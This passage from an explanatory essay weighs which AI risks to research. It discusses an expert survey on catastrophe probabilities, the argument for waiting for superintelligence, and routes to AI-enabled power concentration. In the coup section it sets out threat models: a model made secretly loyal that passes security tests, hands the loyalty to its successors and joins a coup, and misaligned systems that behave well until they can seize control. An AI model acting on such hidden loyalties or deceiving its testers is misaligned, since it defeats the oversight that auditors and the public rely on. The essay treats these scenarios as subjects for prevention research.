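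Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%. Power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment. The chance for misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%.

Power centralisation and inequality both stayed above the threshold, although neither requires a faulty system. Saeri and colleagues conclude that technical safeguards cannot resolve such problems by themselves. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often also best placed to capture its benefits.

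The experts also judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Of 14 sectors, they considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

In a separate question, all the experts named their three biggest concerns, whatever their specialism. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance came eighth, well above its 20th place for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have named whatever was most prominent, or considered factors the severity scale misses. If the scale does miss something, AISI's decision to study critical overreliance seems more reasonable than the severity ranking would suggest.

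### How much weight the numbers can bear

This study counts a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as a "catastrophe", so a catastrophe can be much milder than the word suggests. One panellist noted that a million software engineers on $100,000 a year would lose that much if they were out of work for a year, and that this could happen in a future that goes well overall. Pairing the two thresholds also implies a value of $100,000 per death, whereas US regulators have typically valued a life saved at around $10 million. The 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment therefore includes outcomes far less severe than social collapse.

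The experts also seem to have interpreted the threshold differently. One wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed the catastrophic level of "$20b per year", apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years. On that reading, a catastrophe from cyberattacks is close to certain, yet the panel's average was 21%. Others presumably had a single very large event in mind, or disagreed about present losses. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks already cost more than that each year. After the change, no level covered losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

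The severity scale also puts unequal harms on the same level. An authoritarian takeover, for example, is on the same level as a $100 million financial loss. Saeri and colleagues concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, experts had to rate a risk that could cause several kinds of harm by the highest level that any of those harms reached. This rule favours broad categories because they have more ways to reach the top level.

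The five-year horizon strongly affects the ranking. If a state installed an obedient army in 2029 and turned it on its citizens in 2033, the repression would not count. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), explains that five years was near enough for grounded judgement and far enough to include emerging risks. That is a fair reason, but the horizon makes the study a poor guide to anything that builds up over decades.

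The averages hide much disagreement. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. If half of a panel said 0% and the other half 40%, the mean would be 20%, which nobody believed. The confidence intervals show how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth. Even these intervals overlap for the top five risks, whose severity scores differ by only 0.05. The list is therefore better evidence that these five belong near the top than that dangerous capabilities should come before power centralisation.

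The estimates may be too high. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts did. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms, but the results could still be several times too high. The study also has no baseline estimate of how likely the same harms are from all causes. Vasco Grilo asked about this under *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the forum post in which Slattery (2026), a co-author, announced the study. If experts had given about the same estimates for all causes as for AI, AI might simply have become associated with risks that existed anyway.

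Recruitment could bias the numbers in the same direction, because people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The researchers found experts through a database, colleagues' nominations and professional networks, and other experts volunteered on a public form. Of the 826 people invited through the database and nominations, 163 completed the survey. About 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked at a frontier AI company. The panels also differed from one risk to the next, because people rated risks in their own specialisms. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, compared with 163 for lack of transparency, so the 12% for environmental harm comes from a small group who chose that subject.

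The scale did not fit AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could themselves be harmed. None of its ten kinds of harm included harm to AI. The researchers told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate", and several said their ratings mostly reflected confusion about this. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that there was nothing to worry about, but thought the remaining possibility could involve far more suffering than all factory farming to date. The highest of the scale's five levels starts at a million human deaths, so experts could not use it to express such a view. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned that its low ratings do not mean it is unimportant. They still included it in their headline finding that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophe.

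The 24 probabilities can't be added together, because the categories overlap and some of the risks cause others. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Slattery describing competitive dynamics as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". For example, if competition leads a company to release a model that helps someone build a weapon, the same deaths could count under three categories.

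### A worked example

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how permanent each harm would be, beyond what the scale implies, or how much research would reduce it. Anyone who wants to turn their probabilities into priorities has to supply those values. The last two columns here are assumptions, made up to show the method:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe (from the study) | Chance that the catastrophe is permanent (assumed) | Share of the risk that one research programme removes (assumed) |
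|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 5% | 2% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 40% | 1% |
| False information | 12.8% | 10% | 4% |

Let a temporary catastrophe count as 1 and a permanent one as *W*, which is a value judgement about how much worse permanence makes things. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *q* the chance that it is permanent and *t* the share that research removes, then:

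score = *p* × (1 + *q* × (*W* − 1)) × *t*

With *W* at 10, for example, power centralisation scores 18 × (1 + 0.4 × 9) × 1, or about 83. Leaving tractability out means setting *t* to 1 for every risk. Scores are comparable only within a row:

| What counts | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability only | **21** | 18 | 13 |
| Probability and tractability | 42 | 18 | **51** |
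| Probability and permanence, *W* = 10 | 30 | **83** | 24 |
| All three, *W* = 10 | 61 | 83 | **97** |
| All three, *W* = 100 | 250 | **731** | 558 |

Each risk comes first in at least one row. When all three criteria count, power centralisation ranks above false information if a permanent catastrophe is more than about 17 times as bad as a temporary one. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore fund different projects because one sets *W* at 10 and the other at 100.

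The assumed facts matter just as much. If the programme on power centralisation removed 2% of the risk instead of 1%, its score in the fourth row would double and it would come first there too. If only 20% of such catastrophes were permanent, false information would come first even with *W* at 100. The lower figure is quite possible, since some of the study's "catastrophes" are just very large financial losses.

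The difference between the study's two scenarios is a poor measure of tractability. The chance of catastrophe falls by about 43% for weapons and cyberattacks and 39% for power centralisation, but those figures cover everything that governments and companies might do together, so they are of very little use for estimating what one more research team would add. The experts may also have imagined different measures, because the survey left "pragmatic" vague. An organisation that ranks risks using *q*, *t* and *W* should publish its values for them, so that others can see which one decides the result.

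### Whether future risks draw attention from present harms

Some critics think that future risks already get too much attention. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on risk assessment in public debate, discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a more measured view from the UK House of Lords, which held that catastrophic risks were less likely but possible, and that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The same paper objects that neither side has properly considered poorer countries. It argues that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk encourages investment that burdens the global South, and gives misinformation in Kenya as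 an example of harm that people there faced even before large language models.

The claim that discussing future risks distracts people from present harms is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms.

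This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry, but it does not settle what happens in institutions, where money and time are limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and lists funding, expertise, regulatory attention and how official agendas are set as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. It would be useful to track grants, staff and parliamentary time before and after governments took up existential risk, to see whether work on present harms shrank or grew more slowly than it otherwise would have.

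Such a test would also have to establish the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks down one version of the distraction argument, which claims that talk of existential risk creates hype and investment that distract from present harms. For this to be true, the hype has to exist, the talk has to have caused it, and the hype has to reduce attention to present harms. The second step is doubtful because it is simpler to suppose that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that rapid investment then made people worry about existential risk. The third does not follow automatically, since companies have their own reasons to care about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

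The two kinds of research can also share a subject. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm today's AI does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse, even if nobody builds a misaligned superhuman system. The paper presents this as a first step and does not estimate the size of the effect. Where the connection holds, a funder does not have to choose between the two. A study of how grid operators come to trust a faulty system could help prevent a blackout next year and also show how people might hand over decisions that they later cannot take back. Research on biased hiring software and research on nuclear escalation have much less in common, so a funder who can afford only one still has to choose.

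## Deciding what cannot wait for better AI

Anyone who chooses a risk to study also has to decide when to study it. If AI far more capable than today's arrives within a decade or so, it may redo much of the research that funders pay for now, and do it better.

### The case for waiting

Some problems, such as who may own the asteroids, will probably become urgent only once someone has built superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any human. If the superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and earlier work on asteroid law will have been pointless. If it is aligned, people can get better answers from it than any institute could produce today. On this argument, effort should go to alignment first.

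In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), two researchers at Forethought, give the fullest reply to the argument for waiting, though they accept part of it. They write that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value, because the early effort matters only until the AI arrives.

Greg Colbourn, a commenter on the forum post in which Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) announced the paper, went further. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 90% if anyone builds superintelligence, which would make work on anything else nearly worthless. Moorhouse replied by comparing someone who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. Work on the other problems helps only if no takeover happens, so it is worth 40/99, or about 0.4 times, as much to the first person as to the second. At Colbourn's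 90%, it is worth about a tenth as much as it is at 1%.

The same pessimism makes work on preventing takeover 60 or 90 times as important, which is a strong reason to shift money towards alignment. But the calculation assumes that an extra researcher would achieve as much in one field as in the other. MacAskill doubts this in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He judges that people who move into neglected areas such as AI rights generally add more value than additional technical safety researchers. His opinion is informed, but nobody has measured the difference.

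### A century of progress in a decade

The main reply depends on speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine that all the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 had been made in the ten years after 1925. The atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

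Technology would advance much faster while people still thought, learned and held elections at the old pace. If everything sped up equally instead, the same history would happen faster.

To show that this could really happen, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate "AI research effort", the number of human researchers it would take to match the research done by all AI systems together. Their argument has five steps:

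1. Developers were using about 4.5 times as much computing power each year to train their largest models, and better algorithms made that power about 3 times as effective. Together these gains exceed tenfold a year, and the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling at about the same rate.
2. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying 10 by 2.5 gives 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%.
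3. At some point AI research effort will match that of all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely within two decades.
4. A century's worth of progress in the decade after that would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold. This allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work.
5. Experiments and equipment would slow things down, so they round the requirement up to 1,000 and multiply it by ten, which gives 10,000.

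They then compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers:

| | Cautious scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | No growth | 2x a year |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Computing power for running models | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort | 5x a year, or 10 million-fold in total | 25x a year, or 100 trillion-fold in total |

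The cautious scenario exceeds the requirement by a factor of 1,000. (The paper's text later gives a factor of ten billion, which does not match its table, but the conclusion holds with the smaller number.) The aggressive scenario assumes a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI. For this to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance of that.

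The tenfold allowance for experiments is the weakest step, because it is a guess. If a field must wait five years for drug trial results, a million more researchers may not help much. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments or replace some with simulations, and that fast progress in fields such as mathematics and computer science could keep the average high. But the average may be the wrong measure, because a century of progress in mathematics with little in medicine or engineering would not produce the same upheaval as the real twentieth century.

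Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale exists on which one more unit always means the same improvement in AI ability, so a 25-fold increase in computing terms need not mean 25 times as much useful research. The trends have at least not slowed down, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, although Lewis's objection applies to those measures too. A century of progress in a decade is a serious possibility, but the factor of 1,000 makes it look more certain than it is.

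### When waiting fails

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it would greatly affect how good the present and future are. They argue that waiting for superintelligence could fail mainly because a challenge may arise before superintelligence can help with it, or because the best opportunity to deal with it may pass before then.

| Grand challenge | An example | Why waiting may fail |
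|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems behave well until they can seize control | Arises early |
| Destructive technology | Someone secretly builds a lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth | Arises early |
| Concentrated power | A small group uses AI to stage a coup | Arises early, and opportunities pass early |
| Damage to public reasoning | Anyone can get expert arguments for any falsehood | Arises early |
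| Value lock-in | A regime stores its values in AI systems that never change | Opportunities pass early |
| Digital minds | Companies own AI systems that may be conscious | Opportunities pass early |
| Space | One country takes most of the Solar System's resources | Opportunities pass early |
| Competitive pressure | States that neglect safety grow fastest | Opportunities pass early |

They add two more. One is to make sure people get the enormous benefits available, and the other covers challenges nobody has thought of yet.

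Seizures of power are the clearest case of a challenge that arises early. An AI takeover is easier if powerful humans help with it, so a takeover by humans using AI will probably become possible first. Superintelligence could not then restore the balance of power, because the people who had taken over would control it.

Opportunities can pass early in several ways:

- Precedents. Governments are already settling norms on autonomous weapons. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last important one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
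- Time lags. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and most politicians serve terms of several years. Those in office when an intelligence explosion starts may still be there when it ends.
- Ignorance about who will win. The United States and China could each promise to share power if it reaches superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to make the deal.

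The bargain over who will win is the most fragile of these, because a country that feels sure of winning will not sign, and one that signs may break its promise. The point about time lags is harder to dispute, since it depends only on institutions staying about as slow as they are now.

Early work can also change how soon AI helps and whom it helps. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that British and American civil servants on sensitive work could not easily use the best models available to the public. A government that sorts out procurement and security before a crisis could get good advice months earlier. MacAskill and Moorhouse are willing to leave a few problems for later, including nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences, because both will probably come late. They still want at least some people to develop expertise in these areas.

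### Decisions that are hard to undo

Digital beings are AI systems that might have experiences or interests. Nobody knows what would make a machine conscious, so companies will probably create vast numbers of these systems before anyone can tell whether they can suffer. Companies will be under pressure to make AI companions act as if they had feelings. They will also be under pressure to train AI systems to deny having any, because rights for AI would be expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens, which farmers have bred to grow as fast as possible. By the time anyone could tell whether these beings suffer, whole industries could depend on owning them.

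Generous rights could be just as hard to withdraw, especially votes for minds that can copy themselves. Rights to own property or make contracts could reduce AI systems' reasons to seize power by giving them a peaceful way to pursue their aims, but would also give them more power to start with. There is almost no evidence on which outcome is more likely.

A country could make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space, without any fighting. Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a country that built self-expanding industry elsewhere in the Solar System could become far richer than everyone else combined. Other star systems may also be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely.

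Space governance is the most speculative of the examples. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an institute for it but expresses much less confidence in this proposal than in its others, because space might matter only late in an intelligence explosion. Launch capacity may matter sooner. An episode listed in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space.

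Values can become permanent because AI can store and copy them exactly. A ruling group could exploit this, but people with good intentions could create a similar danger. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty for ever, even if both came to regret it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued against aiming for any particular utopia, because locking in today's best guesses would also lock in mistakes that people cannot see yet.

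The most useful early decision is often one that keeps a question open. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System. Negotiators could agree on that without knowing how to divide up the stars.

### Whether research can help in time

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) agrees that alignment will not solve everything, and lists AI welfare, gradual disempowerment, permanent mass unemployment and moral error among the remaining problems. But Dickens argues that if transformative AI arrives within a decade, the usual response of writing research agendas and funding people to work through them will be too slow. Some comparable philosophical problems have seen very little progress in 300 years. There are also several post-alignment problems, and failing at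 any one of them could be catastrophic.

Dickens considers four alternatives:

- Research into which approach would help with all the problems at once. This is useful, but its value falls quickly, because at some point people have to choose a plan.
- A pause in frontier AI development until people know how to solve the problems.
- Human-level AI first, then a pause while that AI helps with the hard questions. The danger is that AI will be better at AI research than at philosophy, so an intelligence explosion could come before the answers.
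- Superintelligence that does the philosophy itself. But trainers cannot easily judge the quality of its work: experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether Kant is better than Hume. People may also ignore a correct answer. Most moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, and it continues.

Dickens prefers a pause but doubts that one is achievable or would help, since most people don't care much about subjects such as wild animal welfare. One commenter, Tax Geek, also wants a global pause but replied that an individual researcher has no obvious way to cause one and may be able to do something about inequality or concentrated power. Another, calebp, argued that if humans can make progress on these problems, human-level AI can too, and that very powerful AI will almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are now.

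Dickens's objection is most convincing for moral philosophy, where nobody can say how close an answer is. It is weaker for practical problems. Writing a rule that lets civil servants use secure AI models, for example, does not require settling a 300-year-old philosophical argument.

Research can also help without solving a problem completely. Suppose a good future requires success on five independent problems, each with a 50% chance, so the chance of succeeding on all five is about 3.1%. Raising one of those chances to 60% increases the total to 3.75%, a gain of one fifth, and raising all five to 60% increases it to 7.8%. The example supports Dickens's preference for measures that help with everything at once, but it is no reason to abandon work on single problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour broad measures, such as better forecasting tools and more capable officials.

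### How much research AI does already

Both sides need to know how soon AI will do most research, and the evidence comes mainly from companies studying themselves. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development. The company based the estimate on ratings from its own models and put the share at under 1% in February.

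Even when AI does a large share of the work, the remaining work limits how much faster research can go. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. This is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in that report that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

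Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its survey on how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also thought the report overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automates it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. Anyone waiting for a clear signal may therefore not get one.

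AI has improved quickly on tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which models must reproduce the results of published papers. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every four months. MacAskill and Moorhouse had extrapolated from a doubling time of seven months.

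Judgement is harder to measure. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude picked a better next research step than the human did in 64% of cases, up from 51% five months earlier. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Anthropic chose sessions in which the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. That selection makes the human easier to beat. The company also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to judge which problems matter most.

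These figures strengthen the case for waiting, because useful help may come soon, but they also support Dickens, because they leave less time for conventional research. The order in which AI gains abilities matters more. Forethought expects philosophy and strategy to lag behind other skills, since correct answers are scarce and few people can judge the work. MacAskill already finds ChatGPT extremely useful for analytic philosophy, so the lag may be short. But if AI research speeds up first, even a one-year lag could cover the period when people make the most important decisions.

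A pause would give slower work time to catch up. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic now says it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause, so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up. Dickens wants an actual pause, which goes much further, but researchers could start preparing now for how to verify one.

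### Sorting a problem

A topic such as "space" is too broad to sort, so the first step is to divide it into separate decisions. For each decision:

1. Estimate the earliest date at which someone could make it in a way that is hard to reverse. Then estimate when trustworthy AI advice will exist and the people in charge will actually use it.
2. If the decision could come first, or if a good opportunity to influence it will pass first, work now. If nobody can make real progress in the time available, work on delaying the decision.
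3. If the advice will probably come first, ask whether preparation would make it arrive sooner or work better. If so, prepare by collecting data, building tests and training the people who will use it.
4. Otherwise leave the problem, but keep a few specialists and set a trigger for looking at it again. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI automating half of the labour of machine-learning researchers could mark the start of an intelligence explosion, and that would be a reasonable trigger here too.

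The dates will be rough estimates. When their ranges overlap, it usually makes sense to do some inexpensive work now, because preparing unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake than missing the only opportunity.

Rules on space mining and orbital data centres belong under "work now", because companies and governments could set precedents within a few years. Forethought estimates that the whole space industry spends tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, so a small team may be enough to influence these rules. A temporary ban on interstellar probes also belongs under "work now", if negotiators can easily add it to a treaty. How to divide other star systems belongs under "leave", because the ban would allow time to get better advice.

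The question of which AI systems are conscious belongs under "prepare". People are unlikely to answer it within a decade, but they can collect careful judgements from philosophers and build tests that separate good reasoning from flattery. Someone other than the AI companies should control that work, because an AI adviser trained by its owner to deny being conscious would be useless on this question. The question of whether companies may train models to make such denials belongs under "work now", because companies are already deciding what their models say about themselves. Votes for digital beings belong under "leave". A parliament that owed its majority to billions of copied voters would be unlikely to take their votes away, so lawmakers have good reason to wait to grant those votes until they know who or what would be voting.

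## Studying concentration of power

Seizures of power are among the most urgent problems. A ruler with an obedient AI army would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse. The same could happen in companies and other large organisations, whose leaders have always depended on many people.

*Extreme power concentration*, an assessment by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Few of these people have had a formal say in what their organisation did, but its leaders had to convince them that the work was good, or at least acceptable.

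In *Local Politics in Nations and Empires*, the economist Roger Myerson (2024) explains how leaders' need for other people has made them accountable. In his account, anyone competing for power needs active supporters, who expect a reward if their side wins. After winning, the leader needs less support and is tempted to forget them, and supporters who foresee this will not join in the first place. Successful leaders have therefore let key supporters meet regularly in a council or court, where they could share information and abandon a leader who cheated any of them. If AI systems did the fighting and the administration, a leader would have far fewer supporters to reward and little reason to accept a council.

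### Why the number of people matters

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7%. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only 10 people, each with the same chance of refusing, the chance that nobody exposes it rises to about 95%.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that officers decide independently, which is probably wrong. An officer who receives a doubtful order looks at what the other officers are doing, since nobody wants to end up on the losing side. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* treats coups as coordination problems for this reason.

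Changing the example slightly shows how much this matters. Suppose the order looks lawful nine times out of ten, and everyone obeys. One time in ten it looks criminal, and each person then has a 5% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 0.5%, but the chance that nobody refuses is now about 90% with 1,000 people and 96% with 10, so replacing 990 of them with machines hardly helps the plotters. In this case, the main protection is whatever helps people recognize that an order is criminal.

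Machines might also refuse orders. If 990 copies of one model all respond to an order in the same way, they add only one check rather than 990. If the model has a 50% chance of refusing, the plotters' chance of success falls from 95% to about 48%. The people who train the model largely determine how likely it is to refuse, so they matter as much as the officers used to.

Real plots also differ from the example in that plotters choose whom to ask, many participants don't know what they are part of, and a coup can survive a few refusals. The arithmetic shows how automation could help plotters, but historians would have to establish how much protection the need for many participants has given in practice.

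### What counts as extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. It considers concentration of power extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. 80,000 Hours describes the end point as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future.

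A coup in one medium-sized country would meet neither standard, though it could be a disaster for the people there. 80,000 Hours treats it as a possible step towards the extreme case. The broader idea of power concentration is more useful for most research because it includes such steps. It means that a small group gains lasting control over decisions that many people used to share.

Stead and Hobbs's second part also creates a difficulty. A decent ruler with an obedient AI army has acquired the power and may have entrenched it, but has not yet disempowered anyone. A government that waited for all three parts before acting would probably be too late. Watching for each part separately would be better, and it fits Stead and Hobbs's aim of finding places to intervene.

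An AI-backed regime would differ from earlier ones in how entrenched it could become. Past rulers could lose power because their generals turned on them, workers and soldiers stopped cooperating, a rival state grew stronger, or they died. Stead and Hobbs describe how AI could weaken all four limits. Loyal AI systems could replace the generals and workers, a growing lead in AI could keep rivals behind, and systems trained on a ruler's values could continue to apply them after the ruler dies.

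### Three routes to a sudden seizure

The Forethought report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three risk factors, each of which gives a different group the opportunity to seize power.

**AI loyal to one leader.** In one scenario, a head of government automates much of the army and civil service, and the developers train the systems to obey the chain of command, with that leader at the top. After losing an election, the leader orders the systems to hold the capital and run the ministries whose staff have walked out. None of this requires hacking or secrecy. The best time to prevent it is years earlier, when officials approve the design and human officers can still object, but a war or an arms race could rush that approval.

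**Hidden loyalties.** In this scenario, the plotters need not hold any office. Someone with influence over training at an AI company makes a model secretly loyal to them. The model helps build its successor and passes the loyalty on. The armed forces eventually buy a later version, which passes their security tests and then takes part in a coup.

This route has several unproven steps. Unlike the simple hidden objectives in experiments so far, a useful loyalty would have to survive further training, carry over to new models and stay inactive until an opportunity arose. 80,000 Hours adds that outsiders would find such a loyalty especially hard to detect if one company had much more sophisticated AI than everyone else. Auditors would then have weaker tools than the system's makers.

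A few people in a company or government could have exclusive access to AI systems far stronger than anyone else's. They could use them to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade officials or break into computer networks. The group could take power even if the armed forces had automated little, by building its own force in secret or persuading others to give up power. If the armed forces had automated, the group could hack many military systems at once and disable them or turn them against the government.

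80,000 Hours acknowledges that gaining power through cognitive advantage alone sounds even more like science fiction than other scenarios. It would require a large intelligence explosion, because a lead of a few months means little if AI improves only modestly in that time. But the starting condition already exists, since companies use some models before the public can.

These factors are more dangerous together. A rule that military AI must obey the law would block the first route, but AI with a hidden loyalty could break it, and exclusive access would make the loyalty harder to find. The plotters might not need to defeat the whole army. In several historical coups, a few battalions took power by persuading the other forces not to intervene.

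### Slow concentration

Over decades, a company or country can also gain control without breaking a law, for example by outgrowing everyone else. If a company produces 1% of the world's output and grows by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%, it reaches half of world output in about 12 years and 99% in about 24. At 10% growth, it would need about 70 years to reach half.

To grow this fast, the company would have to keep its advantage throughout. Competitors would copy the technology, workers and suppliers would demand a share, and governments would want to tax or break up the company. 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns even 1% of world GDP. It thinks a company could outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort and privileged access to the most powerful technology.

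Wealth can influence politics long before it reaches such levels. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Zuckerman compares the influence of the largest AI companies with that of the industrial fortunes that corrupted democratic politics in the United States during the Gilded Age, in the late nineteenth century. The comparison is helpful because it describes a way of concentrating power that involves no soldiers or superhuman machines. It also suggests that slow concentration can be partly reversed, since later reformers reduced the power of the railways.

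Regulation can reduce the concentration of power or increase it. A government might merge rival AI projects for national security, or set safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. Such measures could be well-reasoned and still leave fewer people in charge. 80,000 Hours points out that more government oversight makes it harder for a company to seize power but could make it easier for officials to do so.

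Researchers need different evidence to study sudden and slow concentration of power. A coup has a date and a group of plotters, so researchers can ask whose cooperation the plotters needed and what would have stopped them. Slow concentration happens through contracts, mergers and appointments that each look ordinary, so researchers have to assess their combined effect. Slow concentration can also make a sudden seizure easier, because a company that governments already depend on would face fewer obstacles if its leaders later tried to take control. The loss of human influence without anyone seeking power is a related but separate subject.

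### Myerson and the local foundations of politics

*An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Myerson, September 2026) describes how power could concentrate slowly even if no one acts maliciously. It divides workers into two groups that the covid-19 pandemic made visible. "Networkers" could work from home because they received information, applied their knowledge to it and sent out new information. "Caretakers" had to be physically present to look after people, places and things.

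Nineteenth-century inventions helped networkers, the people who work in the networks that guide large organisations. Motors replaced muscle power, while electric communication made human judgement useful over greater distances. A growing share of humanity became networkers during the twentieth century, and Myerson thinks this educated middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could reverse the trend because it learns from the kind of digital work that networkers do. Lower administrative costs would then allow organisations to grow larger with fewer people directing them.

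Myerson warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines political institutions unless societies reinforce their local foundations. The 2024 paper explains that in a successful democracy, national leaders depend on approval from local groups throughout the country. Local leaders have their own independent support, and those who govern well can become serious candidates for national office. Autocrats instead make local politics depend on them by giving favoured supporters privileged positions in their communities.

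A mayor with real powers and a loyal electorate is a potential rival to the president and gives citizens who dislike the president someone else to turn to. A national government that could run every town through AI systems controlled from the capital would need mayors less. Central officials have also traditionally lacked local knowledge, such as who has the right to use which field. AI could give them some of this knowledge, though data collected from a distance may still be a poor substitute for neighbours who know the people involved.

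Researchers could follow up this argument by studying which powers local governments lose when they adopt national AI systems, and whether local politicians still win national office. The historical part of the argument is weaker, because democracy spread for many reasons and Myerson does not separate the effect of office work from those of war, wealth or decolonisation. Myerson also describes all current predictions about AI's social effects as informed speculation.

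### Who controls Anthropic

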